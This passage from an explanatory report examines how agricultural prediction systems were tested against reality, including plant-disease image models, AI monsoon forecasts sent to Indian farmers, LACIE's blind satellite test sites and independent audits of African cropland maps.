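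The adjusted figures are predictions. Laajaj and colleagues estimated how the gain varied with management, soil and farmer characteristics within the trials, then calculated the gain at values typical of ordinary farms. The management measures recorded by observers explained only 7% to 8% of the variation in gains. Testing these predictions directly would be hard, because asking a farmer to use the package turns the plot into an experiment and may change how the farmer treats it.

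The study examined how trials go wrong and did not decide whether to release the packages. It recommends testing new products early, under ordinary conditions and without interference from researchers. The evidence comes from two crops in one part of Kenya, and the soybean result does not show that the same package would fail elsewhere.

### Wheat models tested without the yields

Crop simulation models calculate a plant's growth day by day from the weather, soil, sowing date and variety. Governments and researchers use them to estimate how climate change will affect harvests. Nobody can check those estimates in advance, so the Agricultural Model Intercomparison and Improvement Project (AgMIP) tested the models against past field experiments. *Uncertainty in simulating wheat yields under climate change* (Asseng, Ewert and colleagues, 2013) reported the wheat comparison, which covered 27 models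 and one experiment each in the Netherlands, Argentina, India and Australia.

In the blind stage, the modellers received the weather, the soil data, the farming practices and the dates when the wheat flowered and ripened, but not the measured yields or the measurements of growth during the season. ("Blind" meant something different in the American satellite wheat survey, where the analysts did not know which places surveyors would visit.) The simulated yields varied widely between models, but the median was close to the measured yield at each location.

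The modellers then received the remaining measurements and used them to calibrate their models to the local crop. The spread narrowed and the simulated yields moved closer to the measured ones. This improvement shows that local data matter, but it overstates how well the models would predict a new season, because they were scored on the same harvests used to calibrate them.

When the team simulated warmer climates, the calibrated models diverged again. Differences between crop models contributed more to the uncertainty in future yields than differences between climate models did. The crop models' agreement under present conditions was therefore weak evidence of their accuracy in a hotter climate.

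Based on the comparison, its organisers recommended using several models together instead of trusting one. The comparison did not establish whether any single model was fit for use, and its four carefully managed experiments did not cover most of the world's wheat-growing conditions, including fields with heavy weeds or disease.

### Disease diagnosis from photographs

Many smallholders have no plant-disease specialist nearby, but a growing number have a camera phone. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained image models on PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 leaf photographs. The collection covers 14 crops and 26 diseases, divided into 38 classes such as "tomato late blight" and "healthy apple". Each photograph shows a single leaf against a plain background.

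The best model correctly identified 99.35% of the held-out photographs. The team also tested a slightly different version, trained on photographs with the background removed, on 121 pictures from online sources such as agricultural advisory services. That version had scored 99.24% on its own held-out test but identified 31.4% of the online pictures correctly, a drop of about 68 percentage points from either held-out score. With 121 pictures, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, far too small to explain the drop.

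Mohanty and colleagues had checked for overfitting and found no sign of it. A model trained on only a fifth of the photographs still correctly identified 98.2% of the rest. The check could not reveal the problem because all the photographs came from the same controlled collection.

Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, found that the collection was too easy partly because a model could predict a photograph's label from a few background pixels. Lighting and backgrounds apparently differed between classes, so a model could recognise a photography session instead of a disease. Removing the backgrounds did not prevent the failure on online pictures, however. The lighting in a session also affects how the leaf looks, and the online pictures differed in other ways, such as the angle and the stage of the disease.

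Despite the poor result on the 121 online pictures, Mohanty and colleagues described "a clear path" to diagnosis by smartphone on a massive scale, and expected more varied photographs to raise the accuracy substantially. The result was a useful warning, but nobody had taken the pictures with a farmer's phone in a field where the app was meant to work.

### A cassava model in a Tanzanian field

Some of the people behind PlantVillage field-tested a cassava disease model in Tanzania. Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues (2019), in *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis*, trained the model on 2,415 photographs from IITA's experimental fields, choosing leaves with the clearest symptoms. They then ran it on a phone to test it on 120 leaves in a field. An expert had selected 40 leaves with mosaic disease, 40 with brown streak disease and 40 with green mite damage. Half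 of each group had mild symptoms and half had pronounced ones. Most leaves had several leaflets, and the model had to find and label each leaflet.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out photographs | 94% | 68% | 0.79 |
| Field photographs, pronounced symptoms | 92% | 39% | 0.54 |
| Field photographs, mild symptoms | 75% | 17% | 0.26 |

F1 fell by 32% for pronounced symptoms and by 67% for mild ones. Precision hardly changed for pronounced symptoms, so the model was usually right when it named a disease. It mostly failed by missing diseased leaflets. The model displayed a label only when its confidence was at least 85%, and Ramcharan and colleagues recommend adjusting such models to find more cases. Lowering the threshold might catch more diseased leaflets but also produce more false alarms.

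Accuracy also depended on the kind of image. For brown streak disease, it was 73% on photographs and 35% on video of the phone's screen while the app ran. The symptoms are faint and spread across the leaf, and the team suggests that motion blur and video compression may hide them.

Even this field test was easier than ordinary use. The testers wiped the leaves, shaded them with an umbrella in bright sun, and used a single phone model, held parallel to each leaf. They selected no healthy plants, so the test could not measure how often the app would report disease in a healthy crop. Based on the results, the team called for training photographs of mild symptoms and advised using each AI model only on the type of image it was trained on until more varied data existed.

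Researchers later compared Nuru, a phone app for diagnosing plant disease, with farmers and the agricultural extension workers who advise them. Such a comparison can show whether an app diagnoses disease better than its users would without it, which a score on held-out test data cannot.

### Seven weather models and the Indian monsoon

Many Indian farmers without irrigation must decide when to plant before they know whether the first rains will last. If a dry spell follows, the seedlings may die. The official forecast issued several weeks ahead covers the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at India's southern tip, but the arrival date there has little correlation with the start of the rains elsewhere.

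In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare planned to send local forecasts made with AI. AI weather models learn from past weather records and run far faster than conventional models, which solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. Their developers had mostly trained them to reduce average errors in global weather forecasts over hours or days, which is a different task from predicting weeks ahead when the rains will start in one part of India.

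Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, describe the tests that informed the choice of models. They compared six AI models with IFS, a leading physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The design had several features that a general weather benchmark would usually lack:

- The target was the first five-day wet spell after 2 June with at least as much rain as is typical for such a spell in that place. The cut-off is the median date of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, and it removed about 74% of false starts.
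- The correct answers came from Indian rain gauges. Most of the AI models had learned rainfall from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather with known errors in the tropics.
- Forecasts began in early May and continued twice a week until the rains arrived. Starting only a few days before each known arrival would have hidden false alarms.
- The team counted false alarms and missed arrivals as well as the average error in days, because planting too early can cost a farmer the crop.

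The rains start once a year, so 2019–2024 included just six arrivals in each place, and some models' training data overlapped with that period. The team therefore also ran the publicly available AI models on 1965–1978, before their training data began. However, weather records from before the satellite era give each forecast a less accurate starting point.

The team's baseline was the monsoon's average arrival date in each area since 1901. Nearly all the models beat this baseline when forecasting up to 15 days ahead. Their average error was about two days smaller in the core monsoon zone, a belt across central India. At 16 to 30 days ahead, most were about as accurate as the baseline or worse. The models that gave probabilities were generally overconfident.

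| AI model | Choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS | Used | Low errors and misses, quick to run |
| NeuralGCM | Used | Some skill beyond two weeks, quick to run |
| GraphCast | Rejected | Worse than the average date at long range |
| FuXi | Rejected | Forecast no arrival at all in some summers |
| FuXi-S2S | Rejected | The team could not run it in real time |
| GenCast | Rejected | About 100 times the computing cost, so too few years of tests |

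GraphCast and FuXi were rejected for poor forecasts, and FuXi-S2S and GenCast mainly for practical reasons. GenCast matched or outperformed the others on several measures. Masiwal and colleagues found no model that was best on all measures and in all regions, and they considered the samples too small for a definitive ranking. Their results do not support the claim in the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* that AIFS and NeuralGCM "consistently outperformed" the other AI and conventional models.

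### A baseline that learns as the season passes

The average date is too easy an opponent late in the season. If the rains usually come on 15 June and the fields are still dry on 30 June, a farmer knows that the average date is wrong for this year. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, built a stricter baseline from this observation. It starts with the historical arrival dates and removes those that have already passed:

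P(rains start next week, given no start yet) = P(start next week) / P(no start before next week)

In one area at about 18° north, historical records give a 9% chance that the rains start in the week after 26 June. If they have not started by 26 June, the chance rises to 42%. The two figures imply that the rains start after 26 June in about 21% of years, since 0.09 / 0.42 is roughly 0.21.

Aitken and colleagues argue that a forecaster should not send out predictions that fail to beat this baseline, because some farmers would replace their own beliefs with less accurate ones. NeuralGCM's original probabilities did not beat it. Correcting their overconfidence helped, but beyond one week the AI forecasts alone still did not beat the baseline. A team that had compared the forecasts only with the average date might have sent them anyway.

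The team instead blended the AI forecasts with the historical probabilities:

1. Calculate the chance that the rains start in each of the next four weeks, given that they have not started yet.
2. Take the heaviest five-day rainfall and the lightest ten-day rainfall that AIFS and NeuralGCM each predict for those weeks.
3. Use past seasons to fit a formula that converts all these numbers into a probability for each week and for any later date.

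The formula can rely on the AI models for next week's rain and give more weight to historical records for the fourth week. It also gives a predicted wet spell less weight at times of year when dry weather often follows.

The team tested the blend on each year from 2000 to 2024 after fitting it to the other years. They used the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). For the coming week, the blend scored about 15% better than the stricter baseline. The advantage shrank in later weeks of the forecast but lasted through the fourth. On records from 1965–1978, the advantage was smaller and lasted three weeks. This earlier period is a useful check because both AI models had trained on many of the years after 2000.

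### The forecasts of 2025

The ministry sent the blended forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. Precision Development, a nonprofit that gives farmers advice by phone, tested the wording with farmers first. The messages gave probabilities because the right response depends on the household. A farmer with a second income may accept a 30% risk of a false start that would ruin a neighbour without that income.

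Because of the tests, the team also limited where it sent forecasts. It avoided areas where dry spells often follow the first rains and areas where the rains' arrival date varied greatly over short distances. It selected 32 grid cells, each two degrees of latitude by two of longitude, or roughly 200 kilometres across. This was a reasonable response to weak evidence, but some farmers who faced an especially high risk of a false start received no forecast.

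The 2025 monsoon was a demanding test because it reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. The table shows how AIFS and NeuralGCM performed on their own in the core monsoon zone.

| Measure | Average date | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, 1–15 days ahead | 6 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| Missed arrivals, 1–15 days ahead | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
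| Error, 16–30 days ahead | 6 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False alarms, 16–30 days ahead | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |

Both models were much better than the average date for the first two weeks. At longer range, AIFS had a larger error than the average date and both models gave more false alarms, which supports the decision to send only blended forecasts. The blend's Brier score was about 20% better than that of a forecast based on historical dates alone. Part of that difference arose because 2025 was an unusual year and the historical dates fitted it badly. Aitken and colleagues report that the blend was about as accurate in 2025 as in a typical year.

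These scores describe the forecasting model better than the service farmers received. The monsoon had passed the southernmost cells before the messages began, so only 28 cells received forecasts. In seven of them, the rains had started by the team's farming definition before the first message went out, so the forecast came too late for farmers there. In five more, one message went out one to three days after the rains started. Aitken and colleagues left these late forecasts out of the evaluation because the model did not cause the delay.

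The team caught a failure before it could harm farmers. It found that the AI models alone were not good enough beyond one week, and blended the forecasts before any farmer received them. This does not show that farmers benefited. Michael Kremer, an economist who worked on the project, estimated that such programmes likely generate more than $100 for farmers per dollar spent, but surveys of how the recipients responded were still to come when the university announced the results. One season's harvest could not settle the question either, because a farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed as a precaution may harvest less in a wet year and still have made a sensible choice.

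In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI system to forecast the monsoon's arrival. Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, reports that it covers 3,196 blocks, which are subdivisions of districts, in 15 states and one union territory. Every Wednesday it issues probabilities for up to four weeks ahead. A minister quoted in Outlook Business put the system's margin of error at about four days. That single figure does not show how the error grows between the first week and the fourth, or whether the forecasts beat what farmers already know. The tests of the 2025 blend do not show this either, because they measured a different system over areas much larger than a block.

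## Blind test sites in the American satellite wheat survey, 1974–1978

The Large Area Crop Inventory Experiment (LACIE), which began in 1974, tested whether American officials could use satellite images and weather records to forecast wheat harvests in countries where they could not inspect the fields. NASA, the Department of Agriculture, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration ran the experiment. They checked the method on American farmland before deciding how far to trust it abroad.

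### Forecasting a harvest nobody could visit

The survey's main target was the Soviet Union. After a poor harvest in 1972, the country bought large amounts of American grain before US officials understood how serious the shortage was, and food prices rose. MacDonald and Hall, in *Global crop forecasting* (1980), write that the available information on foreign crops was often inadequate and late. Foreign governments gathered it with outdated systems, and some had an economic reason to delay publishing it.

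LACIE estimated wheat production by multiplying area by yield. The yield came from formulas that related past harvests to the weather. The area came from images taken by Landsat, a series of American satellites that recorded four bands of light in pixels about 80 metres across. The team sampled rectangles of land about 9 by 11 kilometres, called segments, rather than processing every image of a country. Analysts estimated the share of each segment under wheat, and the team scaled the results up to whole regions.

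The analysts had no crop records from the Soviet segments. They identified wheat by comparing the changing colours of fields with the local crop calendar, the usual dates of sowing, growth and harvest.

### The 90/90 goal

The agencies wanted the production estimate at harvest to fall within 10% of the true figure in at least 90% of seasons. They called this the 90/90 criterion:

P(|estimate − true production| ≤ 10% of true production) ≥ 90%

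If the estimates are correct on average and their errors follow a normal distribution, the standard error can be at most 10% / 1.645, or about 6.1% of production. Area and yield both contribute to that error. If the area and yield errors are independent and equally large, each can have a standard error of at most about 4.3%.

A consistent bias makes the goal much harder to reach. If the estimates are 5% too low on average, the standard error must be below about 3.9%. If they are 10% too low, about half will miss the goal however precise the method is.

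A few good seasons could not show that the method met the goal, because a method that succeeds in only 70% of seasons has a 34% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The team therefore also needed to measure each source of error within a season, which required land where it could find out what farmers had planted.

### The Great Plains as a stand-in

The team used nine states of the US Great Plains as a stand-in for the Soviet wheat lands. Farmers in the southern Plains grow mostly winter wheat, sown in autumn, and those in the north grow much more spring wheat. Soviet farmers also grew both types on large areas of dry, open land with cold winters.

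The Department of Agriculture already published wheat estimates for each American state, based mainly on surveys of farmers. These estimates had their own errors but did not depend on Landsat. The team could also send people to individual segments.

A stand-in region is useful only if the method fails there for the same reasons as in the region of interest. Similar climate and crops make that more likely, but an American test could not reveal a problem caused by a Soviet crop or farming practice absent from the Plains.

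### Why signature extension failed

A crop's signature is its average brightness in each of the satellite's bands and the variation around that average. The computer compared each pixel with the signatures and chose the most likely class. Early in the project, researchers hoped to calculate signatures in one segment and reuse them in others. This plan, called signature extension, would have spared analysts from labelling fields in every segment.

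The plan failed because the same crop looked different from one segment to the next. Haze scatters extra light towards the satellite and dims the light from the ground. Suppose wheat has an average brightness of 30 in one band and bare fallow land has an average of 40, each with a standard deviation of 4. A classifier with its boundary at 35 mislabels about 11% of each. If haze adds 6 units to every pixel in the next segment, the same classifier labels about 60% of the wheat as fallow.

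Researchers wrote programs to estimate the haze from the image and remove its effect. But a difference in land use can also make a segment brighter. In the example, a training segment that is half wheat and half fallow has an average brightness of 35. A second segment, under equally clear air, is 10% wheat and has an average brightness of 39. A program that treats this difference as haze will subtract 4 units from every pixel. The classifier then labels about 46% of the segment as wheat, compared with 18% without the correction.

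*An evaluation of the signature extension approach to large area crop inventories* describes a test of the correction program CROP-A on ten Kansas segments from 1973–74. In some cases the program made serious errors that reduced classification accuracy. The test could not establish whether CROP-A worked in haze, because all ten segments had little haze.

The sun's angle caused another problem. *Signature extension for sun angle, volume 1* reports that, when the sun was 35 to 50 degrees from overhead, crops reflected light almost equally in all directions, which made a simple correction plausible. But the correction varied by 15–20% with the crop's growth stage and by 10–20% with the type of crop, so an analyst would already need to know which crop was in the field to apply the right one.

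Soil colour and moisture also mattered, especially before leaves covered the ground, and moisture changed the effect of haze. One group of researchers measured the ratio of near-infrared to red light from a loam soil at ground level, then calculated the ratio Landsat would record from space. For dry soil, the calculated ratio differed from the ground measurement by 2.3% in clear air and 5.6% in hazy air. For wet soil, the differences were 10.4% and 29.5%. A single haze correction therefore could not suit a segment where rain had fallen on only some of the fields.

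Signatures sometimes failed to transfer even between two parts of one segment, a few kilometres apart. LACIE gave up on signature extension for its survey and had analysts label examples in each segment separately, which made every estimate depend on an analyst's reading of the images. The modern transfer experiments found that crop models still lose accuracy in new regions, but those models use many dates and far more labels.

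### How the blind sites worked

To check those readings, the team used blind sites, segments whose crops surveyors would record without the analysts knowing which segments they were. The procedure had five steps:

1. Select some of the survey's American segments at random as blind sites, and keep the selection from the analysts.
2. Have the analysts process all the segments in the usual way, using only the information they would have for a foreign country.
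3. Send people to the blind sites to record the crop in each field.
4. Compare the analysts' estimate of the wheat area in each blind site with the ground record.
5. Compare the survey's total for each state with the official estimate.

Secrecy mattered because analysts might have spent more time on segments they knew would be checked. The results would then have reflected their most careful work rather than their routine work. Random selection prevented the team from checking only the easy segments.

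The comparisons in steps 4 and 5 separate two causes of error. Let A be the total land area of a state. Let p_est be the average wheat share that analysts found in the segments, p_true the actual share in those segments, and P the actual share in the whole state. Then:

error in wheat area = A × (p_est − p_true) + A × (p_true − P)

The first term is classification error, which arises when analysts or the computer misidentify crops. The second is sampling error, which arises when the segments have a larger or smaller share of wheat than the state as a whole.

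Suppose wheat covers 10 million of a state's 40 million acres, or 25%. The analysts find wheat on 15% of the land in the segments, so the survey reports 6 million acres, 4 million too few. If surveyors find that the true share in the segments is 16%, classification accounts for only 0.4 million acres of the shortfall, and better image analysis would recover about a tenth of the missing wheat. The other 3.6 million acres are missing because of the choice of segments.

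Researchers also used blind sites to test individual parts of the system. They ran a second haze-correction program, XSTAR, on images of 23 blind sites from the 1975–76 season. They used images from several dates for each site, whereas the CROP-A test had used only one date.

### North Dakota, 1975

In the first year, LACIE estimated that North Dakota had 5.8 million acres of wheat, which was 4.4 million acres, or 43%, below the official estimate of 10.2 million.

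The classifier was an obvious possible source of the error. North Dakota grows mostly spring wheat, which is hard to distinguish from barley and oats because farmers sow and harvest all three at about the same time. If the team had seen only the two totals, it might have spent the next year trying to improve the classifier.

Results from sixteen blind sites pointed instead to a sampling problem. The analysts' estimates for those sites roughly matched what surveyors found on the ground, so the survey had missed wheat mainly because it sampled too little of the land where North Dakota's farmers grew it. If the classification had been exactly right on average, the sampled segments would have had only about 57% as much wheat per acre as the state as a whole.

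Sixteen sites were enough for this diagnosis because the team compared two measurements of the same land. If the share of wheat varies between segments with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an estimate of the state's wheat share from sixteen segments has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. The difference between the analyst's and surveyor's figures for the same segment usually varies much less. If its standard deviation is 6 points, the team can estimate the average classification error from sixteen sites to within about 3 points.

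The estimates can be right on average even if the analysts misidentified some fields. If they label 500 acres of barley as wheat and miss 500 acres of wheat elsewhere, the total is still right. Such errors are acceptable in a survey of total wheat area, but not in a map used to inspect individual farms.

The team added segments in North Dakota, and the gap nearly closed the next year. This supports the diagnosis, although the weather and the analysts' experience had also changed. The failure counts as caught before harm, because the estimates were experimental and the team changed the survey in response to the finding before anyone used the survey for official forecasts. The blind sites could not have corrected a forecast for 1975, because the comparison with the ground came too late in the season.

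Adding segments at random reduces sampling error, but dividing the land into areas that are each fairly uniform, and sampling every area, can reduce it with fewer segments. LACIE later developed a new sampling plan based on such areas, called strata. *Large Area Crop Inventory Experiment (LACIE). Second-generation sampling strategy evaluation report* found that a stratum could have a uniform density of farmland without having a uniform density of wheat. For example, two districts might both be 80% farmland, with wheat on 60% of the land in one and 20% in the other. If they were treated as one stratum, the estimate would depend on which district happened to supply more segments. Some strata were not uniform even in farmland, but removing one or more of their subdivisions could fix this.

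### LACIE's percentages

LACIE's reports make underestimates look larger than the usual calculation does, because they divide the error by the project's own estimate:

LACIE's relative difference = (LACIE estimate − official estimate) / LACIE estimate

For North Dakota, this is (5.8 − 10.2) / 5.8, or −76%. Dividing by the official figure instead gives −43%, so the −76% does not mean that the survey missed three-quarters of the wheat.

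If r is LACIE's figure, the difference relative to the official estimate is r / (1 − r). The table converts some example values.

| LACIE's relative difference | Difference relative to the official estimate |
|---|---|
| −100% | −50% |
| −76% | −43% |
| −50% | −33% |
| −25% | −20% |
| −10% | −9% |
| +10% | +11% |
| +25% | +33% |

The two methods give nearly the same result for small errors, but for large errors LACIE's method makes underestimates look bigger and overestimates look smaller. An estimate of half the official area gives a relative difference of −100%, while an estimate of twice the official area gives +50%.

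### The second year

GAO's *Crop Forecasting by Satellite* (1978), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found "mixed success" in meeting the project's goals for 1975–76. In the Great Plains, forecasts were accurate for winter wheat but not for spring wheat, and LACIE did not meet the 90/90 goal for the region as a whole.

Estimates for North Dakota had improved, but the survey still badly underestimated spring wheat in Minnesota and Montana. Winter wheat is easier to recognise because it is green in early spring, when most other fields are bare. Spring wheat has no similar period when it stands out. Narrow fields also make wheat harder to recognise, and many farmers on the northern Plains alternated strips of wheat with strips of fallow land to conserve water. If the strips are 100 metres wide and run parallel to the grid of 80-metre pixels, only about one pixel in five lies entirely within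 a single strip.

In Oklahoma, analysts misread some winter wheat fields because the crop looked unusual. Drought had thinned the wheat, and farmers there often let cattle graze on it when it was young. Both can remove much of the green growth that analysts expected to see. Haze may have added to the difficulty. The researchers who measured the loam soil also found that atmospheric conditions could delay detection of drought-stressed wheat by three to seven days.

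More segments would not have solved the Oklahoma problem, because the analysts would have misread drought-stressed wheat in those too. The same error was likely to make the survey underestimate the area planted in other droughts, when buyers and governments most need a good forecast.

For the third year, the team changed the way analysts labelled the images as well as the sampling. Instead of outlining whole fields as examples, analysts labelled individual pixels at points on a fixed grid. The computer sorted all the segment's pixels into groups, and a separate set of labelled points corrected its count:

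wheat share = Σ (group's share of the segment × share of its labelled points that are wheat)

Suppose the computer assigns 40% of a segment to "wheat" and 60% to "other". If 80% of the labelled points in the first group and 10% of those in the second are wheat, the corrected wheat share is 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 38%. Prediction-powered inference, which the crop-map researchers tested in Europe and Kenya, also uses labelled cases to correct a model's count.

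This procedure could correct the computer's errors but not the analysts', because the labels still came from people looking at images. If an analyst mistook drought-stressed wheat for pasture, the corrected total would include the mistake, and only a visit to the field could reveal it.

### Results abroad

The team had no blind sites in the Soviet Union. It could compare its totals with official Soviet statistics when those appeared, but it could not use that comparison to separate classification error from sampling error, as it had done with the blind sites in North Dakota. Errors in area and yield can also cancel out. An area estimate that is 20% too low and a yield estimate that is 25% too high give a correct production estimate.

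MacDonald and Hall present the project's 1977 forecast of Soviet wheat production, made during the season, as a success. It was a real test in the country that mattered most, and the forecasters could not adjust their method to fit a known answer. But it covered only one harvest, and MacDonald and Hall had led the project they were judging.

Results were less favourable in Canada, where GAO reports that the second-year production forecast had low accuracy. Farmers on the Canadian prairies grow mainly spring wheat, the crop that had caused the most trouble in the northern United States. In this case, problems in the stand-in region seem to have correctly indicated problems in the foreign one.

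NASA's 1978 summary, *Large Area Crop Inventory Experiment (LACIE). An overview*, concludes only that the method could successfully monitor wheat in regions similar to the Soviet wheat areas and to the American areas of hard red winter wheat, a type grown mainly on the central and southern Plains. The evidence for the Soviet areas is weaker than for the American ones because nobody had checked the Soviet segments on the ground. The overview calls for more applied research on other improvements.

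The original plan also called for wheat estimates for China, India, Australia, Brazil and Argentina, but the project never produced them. The Great Plains did not represent several of these countries well. Many Chinese and Indian fields were far smaller than American ones, and the three countries in the southern hemisphere had different crop calendars. Independent scientists who reviewed LACIE in 1978 asked for more trials before anyone extended the method to such places.

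## Independent checks of published land and crop maps

LACIE's blind sites let the team check its own survey. Outsiders can audit a published map in a similar way. They draw new test points at random from the whole mapped area, find out what is on the land at each point, and compare that with the map. The result does not depend on how the map-makers collected their labels, so both sides of the dispute over cross-validation prefer such a sample when they can get one.

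### Drawing and labelling the points

Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change*, describe a widely used design:

1. Divide the map into strata, usually one for each map class. If the budget allows, divide it by district as well.
2. Draw random points in each stratum. Give each rare class 50 to 100 points and share out the rest by area.
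3. Label each point from a better source than the map, such as a field visit, a sharper image, or a person's careful reading of the same images that the computer classified.
4. Compare the labels with the map, weighting each point by the area it represents.
5. Report the accuracy of the map and of each class, and the true area of each class, all with margins of error.

Every place on the map must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for the audit. But cloud may hide some places in every image, and others may be too dangerous to visit. An audit does not cover such places, and Olofsson and colleagues ask auditors to report how much of the map is left out.

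### A map that is 95% accurate and misses a quarter of the clearings

Olofsson and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an invented map of 900,000 hectares that shows 2% of the land as deforested between 2000 and 2010. In their example, auditors check 640 points.

| Map class | Share of map | Points checked | Points actually deforested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 2% | 75 | 66 |
| Forest gain | 1.5% | 75 | 0 |
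| Stable forest | 32% | 165 | 1 |
| Stable non-forest | 64.5% | 325 | 2 |

To estimate how much land lost its forest, the auditors multiply each class's share of the map by the share of its points that were deforested:

2% × 66/75 + 32% × 1/165 + 64.5% × 2/325 = 1.76% + 0.19% + 0.40% = 2.35%

The estimated area of deforestation is 21,158 hectares, with a 95% margin of 6,158 either way. Counting the pixels the map labels as deforestation gives 18,000 hectares. Deforestation covers an estimated 2.35% of the land, and the map correctly identifies 1.76%, so its recall is 75%. Its overall accuracy is still 95%, because the clearings it misses cover only 0.6% of the land.

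The auditors would have overlooked the problem if they had not weighted each sample point by the area it represents. The map is right at 66 of the 69 deforested points, an unweighted recall of 96%. But each point in the non-forest class represents about 1,800 hectares, compared with 240 for a point in the deforestation class. The estimate of missed clearings therefore depends on three points, and the weighted recall has a margin of error of plus or minus 21 percentage points. One more deforested point in the non-forest class would lower the weighted recall to 69%.

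Auditors also have to decide which figure matters most. If sample points were allocated in proportion to each class's area, only 13 would fall on mapped deforestation, and the standard error of that class's precision would be about 13 percentage points. With 75 sample points in that class, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Giving each of the four classes 160 sample points would reduce it to under 4, but would raise the standard error of the estimated deforested area from about 3,100 to 4,000 hectares, because fewer points would be left to find clearings the map missed.

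### Eleven cropland maps in eight African countries

In *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023) audited 11 published maps. They drew points at random across each country except Mali, where cropland is scarce. In Mali, they divided the land into four bands of greenness and drew the same number of points from each.

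At least two people labelled each point from satellite images, including monthly images with 3-metre pixels. They did not know what any map showed there. A point counted as cropland if the images showed sowing, growth or harvest in a field that season. The final set had 3,386 points. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 11 maps, with F1 calculated for cropland only.

| Country | Cropland points / all points | Accuracy | F1 for cropland |
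|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 36 / 573 | 0.76–0.95 | 0.29–0.75 |
| Malawi | 31 / 154 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.23–0.76 |
| Mali | 10 / 447 | 0.80–0.97 | 0.00–0.46 |
| Rwanda | 43 / 107 | 0.61–0.87 | 0.42–0.85 |
| Tanzania | 431 / 1,201 | 0.70–0.88 | 0.29–0.77 |
| Togo | 51 / 182 | 0.69–0.87 | 0.20–0.79 |
| Uganda | 26 / 233 | 0.57–0.92 | 0.31–0.57 |
| Zambia | 20 / 489 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.20–0.75 |

The most accurate map in Mali, made by the mapping company Esri and its partners, scored 97% but missed all ten cropland points. With so few points, even a map that found a quarter of Mali's cropland would miss all ten about 6% of the time.

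Rwanda had the lowest average accuracy of the eight countries but the highest average F1 (0.71), partly because cropland is common there, which affects both scores. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing a map within a country than for judging which country is hardest to map.

The maps also differed from each other. On 24% of Rwanda's land, they split almost evenly, five against six. All 11 showed cropland at the same place on no more than 0.4% of the land in any country, although 43 of the 107 random points in Rwanda were cropland. This second figure is less informative because unanimity among 11 maps is a strict test. If each map showed 70% of the cropland and missed different fields at random, all 11 would agree on only 2% of it.

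A majority vote of the 11 maps did not improve on the two best single maps, WorldCover and GLAD. All three had an average F1 of 0.65. Voting helps most when the maps have different errors, and one of the 11 was assembled partly from three of the others.

Such errors matter to anyone who measures farmland by counting pixels. The correctly mapped cropland equals the mapped area times precision, and also the true area times recall, so:

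mapped area / true area = recall / precision

In Uganda, the Digital Earth Africa map had a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.29, so it showed about 2.9 times as much cropland as there was. WorldCover had a recall of 0.43 and a precision of 0.77, so it showed a little over half as much as there was. The two maps define cropland in nearly the same words. The ratios are rough because Uganda had only 26 cropland points, but a planner could get a cropland figure about five times as large from the Digital Earth Africa map as from WorldCover.

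### Published scores and local scores

GFSAD, a global cropland map, has a published accuracy of 91.3% for a farming zone that includes Kenya and Malawi. Kerner and colleagues measured 92% in Kenya and 77% in Malawi. The published accuracy for the zone that includes Togo is 90.8%, but they measured 77% in Togo.

Some of this difference may come from mismatched dates and definitions rather than mapping errors. GFSAD describes 2015, while the audit's labels come from 2019 to 2021. GFSAD's cropland class also includes fallow land and plantations such as coffee and tea, whereas the audit's includes only land in active use. A user who wants to know where crops are growing this year would still get the lower accuracy.

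The audit's own labels have weaknesses too. The labellers worked from images, so they could have mistaken a thin crop for grass, as LACIE's analysts did with wheat in Oklahoma. Kerner and colleagues also discarded every point on which the labellers disagreed, which they present as a way to keep the labels reliable. But places that confuse people probably confuse classifiers as well, so dropping them is likely to make all the maps look more accurate than they are. Labellers could instead discuss disputed points until they agree.

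### Five methods at five sites

A comparison by JECAM, an international network of crop-monitoring sites, suggests that the place can matter more than the mapping method. *Towards a set of agrosystem-specific cropland mapping methods* (Waldner, De Abelleyra and colleagues, 2016) compared five methods at sites in Argentina, Brazil, China, Russia and Ukraine. All five used the same satellite images, with 250-metre pixels. At each site, the team retrained every method on half of the local labels and tested it on the other half.

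Accuracy ranged from 84% to 98%. If all five sites were equally hard to map, differences between sites this large would arise about once in 700 comparisons (p = 0.0014). The differences between methods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). Some sites were harder to map than others even though no model was used at a new site without retraining, unlike in most of the transfer experiments.

The methods may not be interchangeable. One of them, a group of neural networks, was the most accurate at four of the five sites. The statistical test comparing the methods pooled the sites, so the large differences between them could have hidden a small but consistent advantage.

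JECAM's comparison also differed from the audits Olofsson and colleagues describe. Most of its crop labels came from roadside surveys and farm records, and the team scored only pixels in which one class filled at least 75% of the area. A second check in Brazil shows why this matters. The weakest method was 84% accurate against the field labels, but on a sharper map covering most of the site, more than 45% of the land that method had classified as cropland was something else. The two figures measure different things, and the sharper map came from a classifier with its own errors, but the second check included mixed pixels and land that the surveyors had not labelled.

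### The four validation stages

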